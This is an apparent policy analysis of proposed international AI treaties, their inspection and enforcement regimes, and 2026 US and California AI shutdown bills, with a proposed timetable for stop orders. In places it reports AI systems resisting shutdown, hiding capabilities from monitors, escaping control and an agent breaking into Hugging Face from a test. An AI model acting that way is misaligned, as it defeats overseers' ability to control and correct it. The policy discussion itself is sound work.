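The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Its inspectors measure uranium and install cameras and seals. In the 140 or so countries that have accepted stronger rules, they can also take samples at short notice in places where the government has declared no nuclear material. They cannot force their way in or arrest anyone, and a government can reject individual inspectors. If the agency thinks it is missing something, it can ask for a special inspection. The chemical weapons treaty has a tougher version of this inspection, and MIRI modelled its own version on that one.

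| | IAEA special inspection | Chemical weapons challenge inspection | MIRI's challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can request it | The agency | Any member | Any member |
| Who can block it | The inspected state, by refusing | Three quarters of a 41-member council, on which accuser and accused have no vote | The US or China |
| Time before access | Depends on talks with the state | Up to 4.5 days after the team arrives | 24 hours after approval |
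| Use so far | Two cases, one of them refused | None by 2025 | None (a proposal) |

The chemical treaty's voting rule is much better than MIRI's because an accused country cannot use its vote to protect itself. But the chemical treaty's access rules would work badly for AI. The host may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers before inspectors enter, which would defeat a search for a forbidden training run.

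Inspectors have been better at checking what governments declare than at finding what they hide. By 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members of the chemical weapons treaty had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. But in the 1980s the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found nothing wrong while Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly at the same complex. North Korea refused a special inspection of two sites in 1993 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and handed over 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the treaty organisation's investigators concluded that its air force went on using sarin and chlorine. No member requested a challenge inspection of Syria, though the other members took away its vote in 2021.

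In the Syrian and North Korean cases, the main failure was that other governments knew or strongly suspected what was happening but could not agree on a response that would stop it. A large AI data centre is easier to spot from a satellite than a hall of centrifuges, but easier detection would not by itself solve that problem.

### Sanctions and force

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, opposes countries restricting themselves first in the hope that others will follow. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Leahy and Alfour, proposes a prohibition on superintelligence that takes effect only once a critical mass of countries has joined. Members would then put export controls on countries that build data centres above a certain level, and sanctions, tariffs or embargoes on countries that automate too much of their economy or put general-purpose AI into their military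 command systems. Countries would also keep a right of self-defence against anyone who pursues superintelligence.

The condition removes the fear of disarming alone, but it may never be met. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and it is still not in force. ControlAI's penalties also cover countries that automate too much of their economies, so somebody would have to monitor each country's economy as well as its data centres.

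MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, go further in accepting the use of force. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that governments that understood the danger would want to keep a ban, since no leader wants to die. They would accept military strikes and even war against a country that pressed ahead anyway, and cite the US attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

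The strikes on Iran are a poor model for enforcement. They destroyed equipment, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors lost access. Five months later, the agency still could not verify where Iran's highly enriched uranium was.

Governments can also attack on bad evidence. In 2003 the US and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons Iraq did not have, although inspectors had been back for almost four months and had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by requiring attackers to publish their purpose, their targets and the conditions for stopping. The council would then review the attack, but the US or China could veto a finding against itself.

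### Kill switches in a rival's hands

The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies less on a council. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo explains that if the deal breaks down, the chips made since it began are destroyed, partly through kill switches that the rival controls. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

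Suppose two countries each have 5 million chips when the deal starts and 50 million six years later. If one cheats, the other can destroy 45 million of the cheater's chips and expect to lose 45 million of its own. Both would then have 5 million again, so neither gains much by breaking the deal. Inspectors don't have to prove a violation in court, and neither country has to bomb the other.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggested a cruder form of deterrence that needs no agreement, in which states sabotage any rival's bid to dominate through AI. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, replied that a rival's activity is harder to see than they acknowledge. Plan A's registers and auditors would help states see it.

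The threat to destroy nearly everyone's chips is hard to use for small offences. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for making decisions together, so a dispute over how fast to raise the capability ceiling, for example, could force each side to either give in or carry out the threat. By then hospitals and banks may depend on those chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* rates a breakdown of the deal as a bigger risk than secret projects.

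### Whether rivals would agree and comply

Many experts doubt that countries could even begin to enforce limits on each other. NIPP (2026), a US defence think tank, argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology in which countries compete over chips, factories and talent. It expects China to use a treaty to slow other countries down while catching up, and compares this to Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty. The argument about counting is stronger against a cap on models than against a cap on chips, because inspectors can count chips.

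*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with a serious effort, governments could check rules on data centres within a few years. They would install special verification hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust to run checks without exposing private data. *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians* proposes a far more intrusive method that is available now and would make a limit enforceable sooner. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside AI companies, which would give a foreign government access to internal messages, work logs and code.

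Diplomacy lags far behind these plans. Campbell (*The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, 2026) thinks a sweeping slowdown is unlikely but sees an opening for cooperation on the worst risks. MacCarthy and Schonander (*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026) want the talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practice. In November Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but neither side explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Salib (*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, 2026) thinks China would never accept permanent second place and that Washington should threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

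### What courts and legislatures could still do

A treaty does not override the US Constitution, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a case about military trials of servicemen's wives abroad. The chemical weapons treaty lets a host country take account of its constitutional rules on searches. When the Senate approved the treaty in 1997, it required a criminal search warrant for any challenge inspection that an owner refuses, which is harder to obtain than the administrative warrant for routine visits. Congress also let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The same exception in an AI treaty would let a president refuse inspections of every frontier laboratory on those grounds.

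Courts can also resist orders from international bodies. In 2001 a UN committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets without showing him the evidence. Almost seven years later, in 2008, the EU's highest court issued the first clear ruling in his favor, holding that a UN order did not excuse the EU from respecting basic rights. The UN then appointed an ombudsperson to hear complaints from people on the list, and it removed Kadi in 2012.

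Legislatures would keep some control over changes to the rules. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could lower the compute threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Even with the council's approval, a lower threshold might not bind anyone in the US. A federal appeals court held in 2006 that decisions made by the ozone treaty's members after the US ratified it were not law that American judges could enforce. Congress would probably have to tell a regulator in advance to adopt such changes.

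A halt would be hard to enforce quickly even if every branch of government supported it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) finds that US authorities could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped control. If companies refused to act, the government would realistically have to go to court, and data centres could keep running on backup power. The US would probably miss a 24-hour treaty deadline unless Congress had already created a fast court procedure.

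The weakest domestic check is the power to end enforcement. MIRI's treaty has no end date. A president could probably withdraw without Congress's approval, since the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge when President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan. But a departing country would have to give 12 months' notice, hand over or disable its large clusters, and accept that others might still attack it if it resumed dangerous work. US law could still contain sunset clauses, but if Congress let inspection powers expire under one, China could call that a violation, and sanctions could follow. Under Plan A, no American judge could stop Beijing from triggering a kill switch.

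### China's emergency rules

Few of these checks exist in China. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how the government has added AI to its system for handling disasters. A national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. China's emergency law divides the response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery, and a guide issued in September 2025 applies those phases to generative AI. The guide sorts incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and recommends automated real-time monitoring of model inputs and outputs. Since 2023, companies have also had to register public AI services that could sway opinion and pass a security assessment, which covers whether the model upholds "core socialist values".

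A Chinese company would have little chance of challenging a halt. The courts answer to the Communist Party, and Chinese law bars lawsuits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, which could easily include a treaty inspection. The government also wouldn't need to declare an emergency. It locked down whole cities during the COVID-19 pandemic without using the constitution's emergency provision.

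A treaty would therefore give Beijing little new power over its own citizens. It would add American inspectors, but they would check chips, not how the people who use them are treated. MIRI's whistleblower protections would be much weaker in China than in the US, because an engineer who reported a secret data centre to foreign officials would risk a spying charge and would have to escape the country before asylum could help.

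The difference between the two legal systems could also give American officials a diplomatic argument for limiting judicial review at home. If a US judge suspended an inspection while Chinese sites stayed open, China could accuse the United States of using its courts to evade inspection.

### How close this comes to world government

Under either plan, the US and China would each keep their own army, courts and spies, and each could refuse a demand and face the consequences. Neither could overrule the other and enforce its decisions with its own police, as a world government could do to any country. Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI treaty, compares the arrangement to a defensive alliance between former rivals against a common threat.

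The comparison with an alliance is less convincing for everyone else. The two-member council could amend MIRI's treaty without a vote by the other members, and its technical body could change the limits on research. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and would still face attack if they built a forbidden model. Brazil or Nigeria would have no veto, and leaving the treaty would not free them from the ban. The nuclear treaty also favours a few powers, but it lets members leave on three months' notice without first dismantling an industry. Giving other regions seats on the council would make MIRI's treaty fairer, but each new seat would add another veto.

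The safeguard also depends on the two powers remaining rivals. If they became partners, each could tolerate the other's abuses or help to hide them, and no outside country would be strong enough to object. People who fear that the treaty would work too well should worry most about this possibility.

Secrecy would make such a partnership hard to notice. Intelligence agencies commonly share information on condition that the recipient shows it to nobody else, sometimes not even its own oversight bodies. Scher and colleagues suggest adapting such practices to protect what inspectors learn. The treaty could instead guarantee judges and legislators with security clearance access to this information. Otherwise, officials could order a halt at home based on foreign intelligence that no court or parliament was allowed to see.

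## How pending AI shutdown bills compare

In June 2026 the US had no law written for stopping an AI model, so Commerce Secretary Lutnick used an export law. Politicians put forward at least five proposals in 2026 that would let a government shut down AI systems or halt part of the industry:

- S. 4214, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in March.
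- H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict or shut off a model. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development for a time.
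- California's recommendations of 18 November would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They would also let it cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.
- The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican in the House outlined on 19 November, would create an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

None of these bills is law, and the federal ones will die when this Congress ends on 3 January. Lieu, who will soon hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, wants his bill passed before then, but it is still in committee (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)). Sanders plans to reintroduce the superintelligence bill in January, when Democrats will control both houses, but President Trump could veto it. In California, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation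 (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)).

The table compares the five. Its entries for the September bill and the two November proposals come from the sponsors' own summary and announcements, so "not specified" there means only that those documents don't settle the point.

| | S. 4214 (March) | Kill Switch Act (July) | Superintelligence ban (September) | California (November) | SAFE AI Act (November) |
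|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Enactment | An incident outside testing, such as loss of control | Enactment | "An emergency" | "Serious and immediate danger" |
| Who decides | Congress | Homeland security secretary | Congress, then a new agency | The state; office not specified | Not specified |
| Duration | Until a new law ends it | Not specified | Ban permanent; pause until rules exist | Not specified | Not specified |
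| Renewal vote | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Court review | Not specified | Federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days | Not specified | Not specified | "Due process"; no details |
| Compensation | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Penalty | Not specified | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Not specified | Civil penalties; amount not specified |
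| Exit condition | A law that meets a list of conditions and expressly ends the moratorium | Not specified | For the pause, a working agency with rules | Not specified | Not specified |

### What would set off a shutdown

Under Lieu's bill, the secretary must first decide that a "covered incident" has occurred, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Four kinds of event count if they happen outside testing:

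- A model sabotages an instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability or action from the systems that monitor it.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

Only the last requires anyone to get hurt. If a model removed one of its own safety restrictions without permission, the secretary could act before the problem grew. But this also gives a hostile secretary plenty of opportunities to intervene. Sanders's office says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all recently admitted that their AI escaped human control.

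The bill might nevertheless not have covered the incident that prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began during an internal test, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that one of the models involved was unreleased. The government could argue that the testing exclusion didn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agent had left that environment when it got onto the internet. It would be simpler to state in the bill that it covers systems that escape from a test.

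The bill probably would not have covered the June shutdown either. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, but the model did not resist its developer or harm anyone. Lutnick could still have sent the same letter, because the bill does not change export law.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, separates the events that companies must report from those that allow the government to intervene. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists stolen model weights and loss of control among the incidents to report. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the emergency power applies only to "catastrophic risk", which includes 50 or more deaths or serious injuries. Officials therefore hear about small failures early without gaining the power to shut a company down over each one.

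The superintelligence ban has a more serious problem with definitions. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that the strongest models already qualify. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, uses "surpass" instead of "match", and the same models might be legal under that wording.

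The two documents also differ on models that can subvert shutdown commands. The press release includes them among the banned systems, while under the summary the new agency would supervise the removal of that ability. Engineers need to know which is right because they could face 20 years in prison. The final text may settle this, and courts tend to read vague criminal laws narrowly, as the Supreme Court did with the chemical weapons law, but a company would have to risk prosecution to find out how a court would read this one.

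S. 4214 gives officials no choice over when to act. Construction would stop the day the bill became law at any site that uses AI "at scale" and at most large sites with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. This protects companies against favouritism. But existing data centres could keep running, so the bill would slow the industry's growth without limiting what anyone trains.

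### How the Kill Switch Act could widen

Lieu's bill applies to models that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at cloud prices, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from such a model in the previous year. Very few companies qualify, but the secretary would have to update both definitions every year by regulation, so the number of companies covered could grow without a vote in Congress.

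One practical reason to allow updates is that a dollar threshold loosens as training gets cheaper. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year and better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $150,000 in five years. To keep covering models of today's capability, a secretary would have to lower the threshold nearly 700-fold, which would bring in small companies and universities unless the revenue test and the exemption for academic use stayed in place. Congress could prevent such a large cut by setting a minimum threshold that only a new law could lower.

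Another clause would let the government act against individual users. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, of breaking the law, or of violating the company's terms of service, so a user could lose access for something legal. The secretary could order suspensions only after an incident, and the order would have to be proportionate to it. The bill gives companies, but not users, a right of appeal.

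Outsiders would have trouble checking how the secretary used these powers. Under the bill, freedom of information laws would not cover nonpublic information that companies submit. The secretary must report each order to Congress but has no deadline for doing so and no duty to publish anything.

Enforcing California's cap on recursive self-improvement would require closer inspection of companies than any of these shutdown powers would. Officials would need to examine a laboratory's internal work to find out how much of its research is done by AI systems. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) does not explain how they would check this.

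### How the measures would end

The moratorium in S. 4214 would end only when Congress passed a law expressly ending it. That law would have to guarantee, among other things, that the government approves AI products before release, that workers share the gains, and that new data centres do not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change. But one Congress cannot bind the next, so a later one could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions.

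The lack of an end date matters more, because 41 senators could keep the moratorium in force by blocking its repeal. The export rules in S. 4214 would ban sales of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws, including the rules on union jobs. Few countries would have such laws, so the ban would be similarly hard to escape.

The pause in the superintelligence bill would end when a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set its rules. Outsiders could check this more easily than a condition like "when AI is safe". But a president could prolong the pause by leaving the agency without a head, or end it by approving weak rules within weeks. Britain's wartime identity card law had the same flaw. A deadline for creating the agency and a minimum standard for its rules would help.

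Like Lutnick's letter, orders under Lieu's bill would have no end date. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would then have five days to answer, with no answer counting as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, which would have no deadline to rule. That court took 206 days to decide Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon. The bill does not stop judges from suspending a shutdown while they consider the case, so a company could ask them to do so.

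If a company ignored an order, the fines would reach $7.3 billion in a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's valuation in May. But the attorney general could also sue, and a company that then defied a court order would risk much worse penalties.

California might already have a partial safeguard against a permanent emergency. Under existing law, its legislature can end an emergency by a majority vote in both houses without the governor's signature, a power that Congress lost in 1983. If the new shutdown power depended on the same kind of declaration, legislators could end both together. They would have to choose to do so, though, and California's COVID-19 emergency lasted almost three years, until Governor Newsom ended it in February 2023.

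None of the texts or announcements mentions compensation, so companies would have to seek it under the Constitution. The owners of the gold mines closed during the Second World War got nothing, and in 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment. A developer with a half-finished data centre could expect a long lawsuit and might well lose.

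### Emergency powers before an emergency

On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency". Only the president can formally declare one (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*), so the speech changed no law. Sanders's bills would be ordinary statutes and do not depend on a declaration. If President Trump declared an emergency over AI, he would gain far broader powers.

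In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, Frazier (2026) warns that fear of an AI catastrophe could make it normal for state and federal officials to use emergency powers before any emergency has happened. The Cato Institute's website published the piece in October, a month before the SAFE AI outline and California's recommendations proposed new emergency powers. Newsom had laid the groundwork in September with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cited agents that defeated security protocols and attempts to make bioweapons with AI.

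The warning fits some proposals better than others. Lieu's bill requires an actual incident, though a small one may be enough. A standard of "serious and immediate danger" relies on a forecast, and judges are most likely to defer to the government on forecasts. The powers would also be standing powers in practice, whatever their sponsors call them, because nobody would have to declare or renew an emergency.

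Supporters of a shutdown law reply that governments will act even without one. Lieu argues that the June episode proves the need for a statute, because officials had to improvise with a trade law that offered no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he writes. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI takes no side on whether the June order was wise, but calls the lack of due process for Anthropic a serious problem that Congress should fix quickly. Without a statute, the government can act through an unpublished letter.

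That is a good argument for replacing the export letter with a new law, but a weaker one for adding a law alongside it. If Lieu's bill passed as written, officials could use either its shutdown power, which has an incident test and an appeal, or the export power, which has neither. Governments in a hurry have often chosen the power with fewer checks, as Britain did for its lockdowns. A shutdown law would address more of Frazier's worry if it also barred the Commerce Department from using export letters to cut off a model's users.

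The sponsors also disagree about how many governments should be able to order a shutdown. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, though Trahan's newer outline would keep stricter state laws. Lieu and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. If several states could each order a shutdown, no single official could protect a favoured company. But any one state could make a model unavailable to everyone, since a company that cannot tell where its users are may have to switch it off worldwide, much as Anthropic did in June.

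### A timetable for stop orders

Congress could build the checks that have worked before into any order against a particular model. One version would run as follows:

1. On day 0 the official issues the order, which takes effect at once. The company gets written reasons that name the danger and the evidence.
2. By day 7 a judge hears both sides, with help from an independent expert if the evidence is technical.
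3. On day 30 the order expires unless both houses of Congress vote to extend it for 60 days.
4. A second extension, on day 90, needs 60% of the votes. A third, on day 150, needs 70%, and any from day 210 onwards need 80%.

The last two steps borrow Ackerman's idea of requiring larger majorities for successive extensions. They should survive the 1983 *Chadha* ruling, because the order would end without a vote and any extension would be a law signed by the president. A later Congress could avoid the larger majorities by passing an ordinary statute, but it would then have to specify what it was forbidding and for how long.

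| | Timetable | Claude shutdown, 2026 | Steel seizure, 1952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hearing | Day 7 | None | Day 1 |
| Expiry without a vote | Day 30 | No expiry date | No expiry date |
| Actual end | – | Day 18 | Day 55 |

In June, only the hearing would have happened before Lutnick lifted the order. His letter arrived on 12 June, so day 7 was 19 June, 11 days before the order ended. By day 30, 12 July, customers had been using Fable 5 again for more than a week, so Congress would never have voted and the rising majorities would have made no difference.

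Even the hearing could have been delayed, because 19 June is a federal holiday. Under the usual court rules, a deadline that falls on a holiday moves to the next working day, which was Monday 22 June. A law on stop orders should require judges to hold the hearing on time, even on a holiday.

A judge might not have restored access to Fable 5, since courts often defer to the government on national security and Anthropic might not have finished comparing the model with its rivals by then. But Lutnick would have had to put the evidence in writing, whereas Anthropic says it got only a verbal account. Anthropic's customers would also have learned what the government thought the model could do.

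The steel case shows that a quick hearing is not enough. The steel companies' lawyers were in court the day after President Truman seized the mills, but the judge refused to intervene. The companies won on day 21, but the government kept the mills during the appeal. Under the timetable, the seizure would have ended on day 30, 8 May, unless Congress had voted for it. Truman had invited Congress to act, but it passed nothing, so the companies would have got their mills back 25 days before the Supreme Court ruled.

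The timetable therefore needs a deadline for the ruling as well as the hearing. Judge Lin took 27 days to block the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, and at that pace an order like the one in June would end before the judge ruled. If the order lapsed on day 10 unless the judge had upheld it, at least temporarily, the government would have a strong reason to present its evidence early. Lieu's bill already gives the secretary up to seven days to reconsider an order. Congress could give that job to a judge without making the company wait longer.

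Supporters of limits on AI have reason to worry that Congress could let a sound order expire on day 30 because of an unrelated dispute. Congress let its foreign surveillance law lapse in June. A guaranteed vote in both houses would reduce the risk. For a model too dangerous to release at all, Congress could also let a judge keep a ban on publishing the weights in force after the rest of the order expires.

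Officials could try to avoid the vote by withdrawing an order on day 29 and issuing a new one the next morning. To prevent this, the law could count the total number of days in a year that any order covers the same model. Government requests are harder to deal with because they would not start the clock. OpenAI, for example, held back GPT-5.6 from the public because the government asked. Congress could require officials to tell its oversight committees about any such request within a week, and let the company publish it.
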